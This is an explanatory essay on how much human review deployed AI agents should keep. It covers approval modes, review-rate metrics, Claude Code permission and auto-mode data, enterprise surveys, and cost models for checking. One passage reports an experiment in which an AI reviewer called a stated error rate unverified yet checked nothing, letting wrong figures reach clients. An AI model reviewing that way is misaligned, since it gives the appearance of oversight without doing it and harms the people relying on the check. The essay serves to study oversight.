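# How much human review a deployed AI agent should keep

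## What does it mean to review an agent's work?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions through tools, such as running commands, sending messages or changing records. Its deployer, the organisation or person that puts it to work, decides how much it may do unsupervised. Some actions may require a person's approval beforehand, others may be checked by a person afterwards, and the rest may never be checked. The human side of this is called oversight, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term for any means by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does.

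Reviewing an agent's work can mean anything from one click on an "approve" button to a yearly audit. What a reviewer can still prevent depends mostly on when they look. Following a single task from start to finish illustrates this.

### One bug fix, start to finish

Suppose an online shop has a bug that subtracts each discount twice. A developer tells a coding agent to find the cause, fix it and deploy the fix to the live site. The agent takes half an hour and 40 actions. It reads or searches files 22 times, makes 6 edits and runs commands 9 times, mostly for tests. Then it opens a pull request (a proposed change to the team's shared code), merges the change into that code, and deploys it.

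These numbers are invented, but not absurd. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median stretch of uninterrupted work by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, and that in early January 2026 roughly one stretch in a thousand ran past 45 minutes. So half an hour of work would more likely have been a series of short stretches than one very long one.

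The developer can set permissions before the agent does anything. Anthropic's Claude Code lets users write rules that allow a kind of action, forbid it, or require approval each time. The developer might allow test runs and forbid every command that accesses the payments database. The rules take a few minutes to write and also apply to later tasks, but they cover only what the developer thought of.

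Next comes the plan. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent explores the code and writes a proposal, and normally cannot edit the source until the user accepts it. Say the agent proposes to correct the price on the screen and leave the faulty calculation alone. The developer can catch that by reading a paragraph. Twenty minutes later the same misunderstanding would be spread over six edits and a set of tests written to match. (A sound plan is no guarantee of sound edits, of course.)

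A person can also review an agent's actions at a checkpoint, where the agent stops until the person approves or rejects what it proposes. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Manual mode used to be the usual starting point, but in current versions interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode, where a second AI model reviews actions instead of the person. By default, that model blocks production deployments and the merging of pull requests that no human has approved, so the bug fix would probably still come back to the developer before it reached customers.

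The developer can also watch the agent work and interrupt it. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching suits problems like these, which build up over minutes, but does little to prevent a deletion that finishes in half a second.

Last, the developer can check the result, and the timing of that check matters a lot. If the developer reads the changed lines before the merge, a mistake leads only to a rejected pull request. If the developer looks at the next morning's orders instead, the shop has already sold goods at the wrong price. The developer can easily restore the old code, but can't easily recall several hundred confirmation emails. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects without unreasonable effort or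 expense, and checking such an action afterwards can only inform the next decision.

The agent's own tests also check its work, but no person reviews anything when they pass. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) examined fifty published "loops", which are reusable specifications for how a coding agent does a job, verifies it and stops. Half of them relied mainly on a deterministic test, such as whether a program exits without an error, and one relied mainly on a human checkpoint.

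### In the loop and on the loop

Most discussion of these choices uses two phrases. A human is "in the loop" if the agent needs a person's approval before it does anything, and "on the loop" if the agent acts without waiting for approval but a person can stop it.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) points out that "human-in-the-loop" can mean a worker who labels training examples or a manager who could, in theory, overrule a hiring recommendation. It proposes a causal test, which asks whether the output would still occur if the person contributed nothing. The person is a gate if the output depends on their contribution, and a switch if they can redirect the process but aren't needed for it to run. By this test, a mandatory sign-off is a gate even if it has become routine.

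A gate and a switch differ in what happens when the developer doesn't respond. If the developer is at lunch, an agent behind a gate waits for approval while the shop keeps subtracting discounts twice. With only a switch, the agent keeps working and deploys whatever it has written.

This test classifies most of the human review in the bug fix. Approving the plan, the merge or the deployment is a gate, while watching the run is a switch. Baum and Laux also place on the loop the person who reads logs later and corrects the system's future behaviour, and the person who sets limits in advance and revises them with experience. Their example is a self-driving car that brakes in an emergency. No passenger can intervene in time, but somebody can still adjust the thresholds at which the brakes engage. Much of what a coding agent does is also too fast for a person to intervene, which makes its permissions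 more important than they look.

A system can also combine gates and switches. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a common pattern in which the agent runs alone under normal conditions and halts for human input on a risk signal, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation, or low confidence. Passing a decision to a person in this way is called escalation. The person is in the loop for actions that trigger escalation and at most on the loop for all others.

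### Three numbers that all pass for "the ratio"

Deployers, vendors and managers like to talk about the ratio of automation to oversight as if it were one number. At least three different quantities go by that name:

- The review rate is the share of the agent's actions or outputs that a person examines, before or after they take effect.
- Human time is the number of minutes people spend reviewing per hour of agent work.
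- Agents per person is the number of agents that one person supervises at once.

The bug fix described earlier involved 40 actions in half an hour, or 80 an hour. Not counting the minutes that go into permissions and the plan, a person could review the rest in three ways.

In one team, the developer approves every action, so the review rate is 100%. A half-hour run needs forty approvals at six seconds each. That takes 4 minutes, or 8 minutes of human time per hour of agent work.

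In another team, the agent runs freely until the merge. The developer then spends 10 minutes reading the changes and a minute each on approving the merge and the deployment. This covers 8 of the 40 actions (the 6 edits, the merge and the deployment), a review rate of 20%. But it takes 12 minutes per run, or 24 minutes per hour of agent work.

A third team lets the agent finish each task without stopping, then picks one task in ten at random and spends half an hour examining everything the agent did. The randomly chosen tasks are an audit sample. The review rate is 10%. Ten tasks take the agent five hours, so the team spends 6 minutes on review per hour of agent work.

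The quantities are connected:

human minutes per agent-hour = actions per hour × review rate × minutes per reviewed action

For the developer who approves everything, that is 80 × 1 × 0.1 = 8. Dividing 60 by the result gives the most agents one person could attend to if they did nothing else and no two requests arrived at the same moment.

| Way of reviewing | Review rate | Human minutes per agent-hour | Most agents per person |
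|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 100% | 8 | 7 |
| Read the changes, approve merge and deployment | 20% | 24 | 2 |
| Audit one task in ten afterwards | 10% | 6 | 10 |

Which team supervises its agent most closely depends on whether we measure review rate or human time. The team that approves everything has five times the review rate of the team that reads the changes, but the team that reads the changes spends three times as much human time. The team that approves everything spends barely more time than the team that lets nine in ten tasks go by unseen. The review rate also depends on what is counted, since the developer who reads the changes examines 20% of the actions but 100% of the pull requests, and could honestly report either figure.

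If the developer who approves everything has 20 agents instead of 7, they produce 1,600 requests an hour. The review rate is still 100%, but the developer has only 2.25 seconds for each request.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that when reviewers approve actions as a formality, the agent has more autonomy than its configuration implies. The paper therefore asks for evidence about the approvals, such as how long they take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice a wrong proposal planted as a test. The planted test comes closest to what a deployer wants to know because it measures the catch rate, the share of bad actions shown to a reviewer that the reviewer stops. None of the three ratios includes this rate.

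### From ten levels to five roles

Engineers were arguing about how to divide work between people and machines long before language models. A scale of ten levels of automation goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reproduces the usual version. At level 1 the computer offers no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. From level 7 upwards it acts on its own. It always informs the human afterwards at level 7, does so if asked at level 8, and does so if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human.

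Baum and Laux place the break between gate and switch at the step from 5 to 6, and fairly object that the scale makes it look like any other step. Cummings reports another objection, that such scales divide authority between people and computers but barely address how the two work together. She adds that nobody meant the scales as rigid design criteria and that they gave engineers a language for comparing designs.

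A single level for a whole system is also rather coarse. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The coding agent might read files at level 8, leaving a log for anyone who asks, while the choice of fix and the deployment both stay at level 5. "Highly autonomous" and "closely supervised" would each describe only part of that agent's work.

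For AI agents in particular, the essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published, defines five levels by the role left to the user. In terms of the bug fix:

- As an operator, the developer does the repair and calls on the agent for help.
- As a collaborator, the developer shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over any part of it.
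- As a consultant, the developer gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and carries out the repair.
- As an approver, the developer hears from the agent only when it is stuck, lacks a password, or wants to do something consequential such as deploying.
- As an observer, the developer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that's all.

The essay's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. It illustrates this with one imaginary agent that does the same research task at all five levels of autonomy, with the same model, tools and environment. A very capable agent can be required to consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run unattended on a narrow, simple job. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, also treats autonomy as something a developer builds in. It scores autonomy from the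 code that runs the agent, based on the agent's potential impact and the oversight it is under.

This seems largely right, and it means that no one has to review less just because a model is stronger. The separation is less clear at the approver level, where the user relies on the agent to recognise which actions are consequential. The essay lists this as an open problem. An agent that is bad at recognising them will deploy without asking, whatever level its designers intended. Fixed rules for particular actions reduce this dependence. *Externalization in LLM Agents* notes that a deployer can set autonomy separately for each task and tool, so the same developer may be an observer of test runs and an approver of deployments.

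### The price of checking and of not checking

Every check takes a person's time, and a checkpoint also delays the job. If the developer answers each request immediately, 40 approvals lengthen the half-hour job to 34 minutes. If the developer leaves for an hour just before a request arrives, the job takes more than an hour and a half, about two thirds of it waiting. But leaving out a check may let an error through, and the damage may far outweigh the minutes saved. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) states that continuous intervention would cancel the efficiency gain from automating, and that too little intervention raises the risk of unsafe actions.

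Review gets harder as agents take on longer jobs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve every action in long, complex chains. It asks deployers to combine approval, monitoring and batch review according to each action's risk and reversibility. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) treats human judgment as a scarce resource and recommends research on where to use it, which is a different goal from reducing how often a person has to act.

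Both recommendations assume that a person who reviews an agent's work will notice its mistakes, but automation bias and approval fatigue can each prevent this. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when it is wrong. Approval fatigue, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it, sets in when people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that overly frequent requests can degrade the quality of review. An extra checkpoint can therefore take a few seconds of a reviewer's time and also weaken their review of other requests, including the ones that matter.

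## How much review do deployed agents get, and who decides?

Unlike a single deployer, a vendor can see how thousands of customers use its agents. Anthropic drew on this usage data for its February 2026 study of agent autonomy. In Claude Code, it could follow whole sessions and see which settings people had chosen. On its public API, which customers use to connect their own software to Claude, it could see only individual actions, called tool calls, and could not reliably group them into sessions. It took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls and had Claude classify each one.

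Claude classified 73% of the calls as having a human in the loop in some way, and 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. It classified only 0.8% as irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions in the sample. At that rate, an agent taking 80 actions an hour, as in the bug fix, would take an irreversible action about every hour and a half.

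It would be a mistake to treat the 73% as a review rate. Claude only had to find signs of human involvement, and a person can be involved without examining anything. When Anthropic checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right that a call had no human involved, but it sometimes found a human where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the figure as an upper bound. (A customer may also check the agent's output later, in its own systems, where Anthropic can't see it.)

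Software engineering also dominates the sample, with nearly 50% of the tool calls, while no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Because Anthropic sampled calls rather than customers, a coding agent that edits files 300 times has 300 times as many chances of appearing in the data as an agent that sends one contract. All the calls come from Claude traffic in late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest-looking actions were security tests. The results therefore apply much better to a Claude-based coding agent than to, say, a bank's payment agent that runs on another company's model.

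### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve, a setting in which the agent acts without asking first, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

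Experience may not explain all of this shift. The auto-approve figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from the average newcomer from the start. Anthropic also points out that Manual mode was still the default at the time, so part of the shift may be people eventually changing a setting they never liked.

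Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace approval with monitoring, letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. Their interruptions did not fall, which they should have if these users had simply stopped looking. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, so at least among them, less intervention didn't come with worse results.

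But the API data could also mean that supervision has become impractical. On the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87% of tool calls had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, but also that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If the second explanation is right, people supervise less because they can't keep up, probably on the tasks where mistakes are hardest to spot.

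The interruption rate can't settle this. A user who approves each action can correct the agent by pressing "No", while a user on auto-approve has to interrupt it, so some of the extra interruptions are corrections that would otherwise have been rejections. We would need to know whether people interrupt when the agent is about to do something harmful, and the rates don't separate those interruptions from the rest.

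*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence from outside Anthropic. It collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had opted in to public logging. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, and users interrupted it in 4.5%. In about 46% of turns, users let the agent finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something was broken.

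When they did interrupt, the agent had often just finished a plan and was about to start on it. That step made up 14.7% of the last tool calls before an interruption, but only 0.1% of all tool calls. They seem to have chosen sensibly when to pay attention.

Baumann and colleagues call a session "vibe coding" when the agent writes at least 99% of the code the developer keeps. Such sessions grew from under 20% of the total in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Users pushed back about as often in them as in other sessions, yet a scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines of vibe-coded work, compared with 0.15 in code that humans and agents wrote together and 0.12 in code that humans wrote alone. One explanation is that users notice and complain about a broken button but miss a security hole. Differences between the projects could also account for part of the gap. The sample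 is unusual, since it covers early adopters working on public code, and about 16% of sessions come from the logging company's own repository. It also excludes sessions whose output the user threw away entirely.

People who intervene tend to help the agent continue rather than take over its work. *Atria Dawn* (2026) asked participants to recall the most consequential difficulty in each task. Of the 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty, 76.0% moved forward through human intervention, usually when the person added context or suggested a different method. A person took over the work in 0.7% of them. The paper also cites an OpenAI report in which over half of successful tasks lasting four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

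How long people spend on all this is still unknown. For a simulation of software teams in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, Herbold (2026) found no data on monitoring time and assumed 2.5 hours a week per supervised agent, reasoning that interruptions are rare. But rare interruptions don't show that monitoring takes little time, because a developer can watch an agent for an hour without interrupting it.

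On this evidence, people still supervise the direction of the work and its visible results. Individual commands seem to get much less attention.

### Approvals and standing permissions

When Claude Code asks for permission, users almost always give it. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in March 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97% in August.

Anthropic thinks an approval rate that high suggests many users are clicking reflexively. That suspicion looks justified, because users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, and paid testers in an Anthropic experiment stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The approval rate alone doesn't establish it, since an attentive person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

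Many commands no longer produce a request. Suppose the agent in the bug fix asks to run the shop's tests, and the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, Claude Code saves a rule to the project's settings, and the command runs without a prompt in every later session on that project. The equivalent choice for file edits lasts only until the session ends.

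A rule for running tests is fairly narrow, but many users have much broader ones. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule by hand that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without approval. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs any program it is given, so an agent that can start Python without approval can also use it to delete a folder or upload a customer list. Anthropic considers such rules essentially equivalent to allowing everything.

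The wording doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. The first reading would mean nearly half of users, and the second about a quarter. Either way, the share of users with a handwritten rule was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Other users skip the rules and use bypass mode, which turns off nearly all permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in this mode, and 62% of users had at some point either used it or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.

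The 97% approval rate covers only the requests that still reach a person. If users had exempted mostly routine commands, the remaining requests should be more unusual, and an attentive user would reject a larger share of them. Instead, the approval rate rose by four points between March and August, although the mix of users probably also changed.

### Vendor, administrator, user

Up to three parties decide how much of an agent's work a person sees. In Claude Code, the user can choose a mode when starting a session. Otherwise, the default from a settings file applies, or the vendor's built-in default if no file sets one. If settings files conflict, the administrator's or the project's overrides the user's own. According to Anthropic's documentation, a project's settings file can't start a session in auto or bypass mode, which keeps a downloaded project from loosening supervision for whoever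 opens it. Administrators can also turn off auto mode for a whole organisation or forbid particular actions, and those prohibitions apply even in bypass mode.

The vendor's default comes last in that order, but it applies to everyone who hasn't chosen anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called Manual mode, the old default, "purposefully conservative". Within five months the company had made auto mode, which uses an AI reviewer, the default for most individual customers.

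| Date in 2026 | Status of auto mode |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Optional preview in Claude Code on the Team plan |
| 10 July | Available to all Claude Code users |
| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| By 28 September | Default for Claude Code in the terminal and the VS Code editor, on every plan |
| Late October | Planned default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans |

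Enterprise customers and those who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud kept the old default at first so that their administrators had time to review the change. Anthropic said in August that it planned to switch them within about a month, and it seems to have roughly done so. Aleinikov (2026) wrote in *Claude Code Modes Compared* on 28 September that auto mode had been the default since version 2.1.283. Anthropic applies that default to every plan and provider from that version, but organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in Manual mode. So do scripted runs, where nobody is present to approve actions and Claude Code refuses any that need approval unless someone has arranged it in advance.

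A change of default can have a large effect. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as under the previous default. Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, published the figure a week before auto mode became the default, so it presumably comes from people who had chosen auto mode and were happy to let the agent run. Users who have auto mode only because they didn't opt out may behave differently.

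Vorwerck's customer stories also show the other two parties, administrators and users, deciding how much review to keep, though a vendor picks satisfied customers. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, administrators made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. One engineering manager there then set his own copy not to approve messages to other people. At the payroll company Gusto, a cloud engineer switches out of auto mode whenever he works on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review such high-stakes changes.

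OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has more than one permission mode, including one called Auto-review and one called Full Access.

### Two surveys, one month apart

Companies seemed to become more cautious in the same summer that Anthropic loosened its default. The news site VentureBeat asked them whether agents may change production systems, the live systems that customers depend on, based on automated tests alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in July, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents allowed some such changes or were preparing to, compared with 56% in August.

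The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations that deploy agents. Of those, 32% already allowed certain low-risk changes without human review and 24% were building towards it. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

Neither the July sample nor the August one was random. VentureBeat drew a separate group each month from readers and panel members who chose to take part, so the groups may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. The August group contained more people with the final say over AI purchases (53%, against 44% in July), but that doesn't explain the drop, since the share also fell among those people, from 88% to 61%. If the samples had been random, the margin of error on August's 56%, with 118 respondents, would be about 9 points either way. Chance alone would then rarely produce a gap as large as the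 19 points between that figure and July's 75%, even if July's sample was no larger.

So a month's change in such a survey can show that August's respondents were more cautious than July's, but not that any company tightened its rules in between. The headline figure also counts plans as well as current practice, and plans are easy to revise. The share of respondents who named human review as the reliability investment that would grow most over the next year hardly changed, from 31% in July to 30% in August.

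Respondents had reason to be wary of automated tests. In the previous 12 months, 61% of those whose organisations test agents before deployment had seen an agent or other AI feature pass the tests and then cause a failure that customers noticed.

A company can loosen one kind of review and keep another. For example, Anthropic says that one of its customers, Adobe's merchandising platform team, runs its agent in auto mode to build and check pricing and promotional pages, and that the team's engineers then review the finished pull requests.

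## When is a human check worth its cost?

Adobe's team reviews pull requests but not individual actions, so it has in effect decided that only the pull request review is worth an engineer's time. Most deployers presumably make such decisions by intuition, but a rough calculation needs only four numbers: the cost of a check, the cost of an error, how often the agent is wrong, and how often the reviewer notices the error.

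### The break-even error rate

Before an agent acts, the deployer can let it go ahead or have a person check first. The check costs c_l, mostly the reviewer's labour. The agent is right with probability p. If it goes ahead unchecked and is wrong, the error costs c_w. For now, we assume that the reviewer catches every error and never rejects good work.

With a check, the deployer always pays c_l. Without one, the deployer pays nothing if the agent is right and c_w if it is wrong, which averages out at (1 − p) × c_w. So the check pays when

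(1 − p) × c_w > c_l

Dividing by c_w and rearranging gives the same condition as a threshold for p:

p < 1 − c_l/c_w

An agent that follows this rule escalates whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − c_l/c_w. If an error costs four times as much as a check, the threshold is 75%. If it costs 250 times as much, the threshold is 99.6%. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost, provided the agent estimates that chance accurately. They also prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost. With a 75% threshold, an agent that overestimates its chance of being right by 5 points will act when the true chance is only 70%. Most of the language models they tested overestimated their chances.

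*Queue & AI* (2026) counts the delay a check causes for everything else in the reviewer's queue as part of the check's cost, so the same check costs more on a busy day. The other cost, c_w, should include only the loss that the check would prevent. If a developer has to rewrite a faulty edit whether the fault is found before or after deployment, c_w should exclude the cost of rewriting it.

### Deming's rule for factory inspection

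The statistician W. Edwards Deming used nearly the same rule for parts arriving at a factory. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the version in his book *Out of the Crisis*. The factory divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective one. Inspecting no parts is cheapest if the share of defective parts is below this ratio, and inspecting all of them is cheapest if it is above. The ratio is c_l/c_w, and the share of defective parts corresponds to 1 − p.

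In one of the book's examples, a television maker spent $0.30 testing each integrated circuit. Repairing a set with a faulty circuit cost $30, so the break-even defect rate was 1%, but only 0.015% of the circuits were faulty. Each television contained 60 circuits, and the company tested them all, wasting nearly $18 per set. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, while correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the break-even rate was 0.05%. Mistakes occurred in 0.1% of transactions, so the store should have checked every transaction.

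Why all or nothing? If a factory inspects a random fraction f of its parts, the average cost per part is

f × c_l + (1 − f) × (1 − p) × c_w

This cost is linear in f, so it is always lowest when you inspect either all the parts or none. Inspecting half of them costs the average of those two options, which can't be less than the cheaper one.

A deployer might review a random tenth of an agent's work to measure its error rate, but by the same logic can't justify this as the cheapest way to catch errors. A review rate between 0% and 100% also makes sense if the deployer can tell risky actions from safe ones, because the all-or-nothing rule then applies to each kind separately. The coding agent from the bug fix might be right 99.99% of the time when it runs tests and 95% when it deploys. Checking every deployment and no test runs follows the rule and gives a low overall review rate.

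Deming assumes that the factory tests every finished product before it leaves, which is a poor fit for agents. That test means a bad part always leads to a repair bill. An agent's payment or email often has no final test, so a customer may be the first to find an error.

### Reviewers who miss errors

Real reviewers don't catch everything. If d is the catch rate, a check prevents only that share of the expected loss, so it pays when

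(1 − p) × d × c_w > c_l

In this example, a human check costs $2, an error costs $500, and the agent is wrong 1% of the time. Without review, errors cost an average of $5 per action. The table compares a perfect reviewer with one who catches 13.6% of errors, the share of dangerous commands that paid testers stopped in Anthropic's experiment.

| | Catches every error | Catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
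| Loss prevented per check | $5.00 | $0.68 |
| Result after paying $2 for the check | $3.00 gained | $1.32 lost |
| Error rate above which checking pays | 0.4% | 2.9% |

At a 1% error rate, the reviewer has to catch at least 40% of errors for the check to break even. If the reviewer catches fewer, the operator can drop the check or pay for a better one, which may be cheaper overall. A $4 check that catches 95% of errors costs twice as much but prevents $4.75 of losses, a net gain of $0.75.

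A person's d can also change. In Anthropic's experiment, it fell as the testers answered more prompts, so adding a check can lower the value of all the others. The formula also assumes that the errors a reviewer catches are as harmful as the ones they miss. If developers notice broken buttons but overlook security holes, as the SWE-chat data suggest they might, counting caught errors will overstate the review's value.

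### How long to check

So far, we have assumed that a check takes a fixed amount of time and catches a fixed share of errors. But a reviewer can spend ten seconds or an hour on the same piece of work. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) treats checking as a search and works out when the reviewer should stop.

Suppose each of an agent's drafts contains an error with probability q = 1 − p. A reviewer needs k minutes on average to find an error, and the chance of finding it in the next minute stays the same however long they have already looked. The reviewer therefore finds it within V minutes with probability 1 − e^(−V/k). With k = 5, the reviewer finds 63% of errors within 5 minutes and 86% within 10. A found error takes R minutes to repair, and a missed error wastes c minutes downstream.

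Consider the first minute of checking. The draft contains an error with probability q, the reviewer finds it in that minute with a probability of about 1/k, and finding it saves c − R minutes. So this minute saves q × (c − R)/k minutes on average and costs one. Checking pays only if q is above

q* = k/(c − R)

As the reviewer continues, the chance that the draft had an error they still haven't found falls to q × e^(−V/k). Another minute pays for as long as that chance is above q*. Setting the two equal and solving for V gives the best checking time:

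V = k × ln(q/q*)

Lijo's example uses k = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so an error that gets through takes ten hours to sort out. Then q* = 5/590, or about 0.85%, and the formulas give these results:

| Agent's error rate | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Drafts still wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
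| 1% | 50 seconds | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

An agent that improves from a 10% error rate to 1% saves the reviewer 11.5 minutes per draft, but customers receive exactly as many faulty drafts as before (last column). A sensible reviewer stops when the remaining risk no longer justifies another minute. That level of risk is the same however good the agent is, so a better agent just lets the reviewer stop sooner. Customers receive fewer faulty drafts only once the agent's error rate drops below q*, when the reviewer stops checking altogether.

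Until then, the obvious way to reduce errors is to make them easier to find. If the agent links each figure to its source and this halves k to 2.5 minutes, q* falls to 0.42%, and so does the share of faulty drafts. Deming (1971) gives a factory example of changing the conditions for inspection in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*. A calculation had put the best workload at 60 items per inspector per day, which would have required more inspectors than the company could find. A statistician proposed better supervision and changes to the physical conditions, and after a trial period the best workload had tripled.

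The 0.85% figure would not stay this constant in practice, because it depends on reviewers knowing the agent's error rate and on the particular search curve. When Lijo tried other curves, the share of errors that got through varied. If the reviewer stops at the first error found, slightly more errors get through with a better agent, with 0.84% of drafts still wrong at a 2% error rate compared with 0.60% at 30%. I don't expect real offices to match these figures closely, but the broader prediction that reviewers will use much of an agent's improvement to save time seems plausible.

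### Trusting an agent too much or too little

The best checking time depends on how often the reviewer believes the agent is wrong, and overestimating that rate does a different amount of harm from underestimating it. Suppose the agent is wrong 10% of the time but the reviewer thinks it is wrong 1% of the time. The reviewer spends 50 seconds on each draft instead of 12 minutes, and 8.5% of drafts are still wrong afterwards instead of 0.85%. The shorter check saves about 12 minutes of reviewing per draft, but loses 33.5 minutes per draft once the time spent dealing with the additional errors is included.

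If the mistake is reversed, so that the agent is wrong 1% of the time but the reviewer thinks it is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer checks for 12 minutes when 50 seconds would have been enough. The net loss is only 7 minutes, whereas each missed error loses ten hours. A deployer who is unsure how good an agent is should therefore assume that it is somewhat worse than it looks. Measuring only how quickly the work gets done makes over-trust look like higher productivity.

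Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer rather than on people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures, and could look up the true figures one at a time. In its instructions, a lookup counted as 3 minutes and an error that reached the client counted as 10 hours. When 30% of the briefs contained a planted error and the reviewer knew that rate, every planted error was corrected before the client saw it. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. This saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes per brief downstream.

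The reviewer looked up lines less often but was no worse at recognising errors. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped, because in 26 of 40 reviews the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. The experiment tested one model with the costs written into its instructions, so it is weak evidence about human reviewers, who rarely have the costs in front of them.

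### How many clean audits justify stopping?

A deployer can stop checking once the agent's error rate is below the break-even rate, q*, but has to check work to learn the error rate. If the true rate were exactly q*, the chance of n clean audits in a row would be (1 − q*)^n. Once that chance is below 5%, an unbroken run of clean audits shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is below q*. This takes about 3/q* audits, or 352 for Lijo's q* of 0.85% and about 750 for the $2 check and the $500 error, where q* is 0.4%.

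Even an agent with an error rate of 0.42%, half the maximum the deployer can accept, has only a 22% chance of getting through 352 audits without an error. A deployer who decides in advance to tolerate one error needs about 560 audits instead. If the auditors miss half the errors, 352 clean audits show only that the true rate is below about 1.7%. At half an hour each, 352 audits take 176 hours, which is worthwhile only for a kind of task that the agent will do thousands of times.

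AI judges can reduce the cost of review. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for choosing, item by item, whether to use an AI judgment, a human one, or an AI judgment followed by a human check. In simulations, it cost up to 39% less than the cheaper of using only people or only AI. But the deployer can't simply count the AI's verdicts as audits, because the procedure depends on how often the AI judge is wrong. If that rate is unknown, people first have to label a pilot sample that the AI has also judged.

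Deming would have objected to any such count for an agent that keeps changing. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975), he argued that a manufacturer can't rationally predict how a process will behave unless it is in statistical control, meaning that its variation is stable and random. The count therefore starts again after a model update, which may change the process that produced the clean record. It also starts again with a new kind of task, which certainly changes the process, since 352 correct bug fixes are no evidence about database migrations.

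Restarting the audit count after a minor update may be too strict, because the new version of a good agent is probably good too. But without new audits, the deployer can't tell how much of the old record still applies. An agent that does ten tasks a day needs more than a month to collect 352 audits, so if the vendor updates the model every month and each update restarts the count, the deployer will never reach 352.

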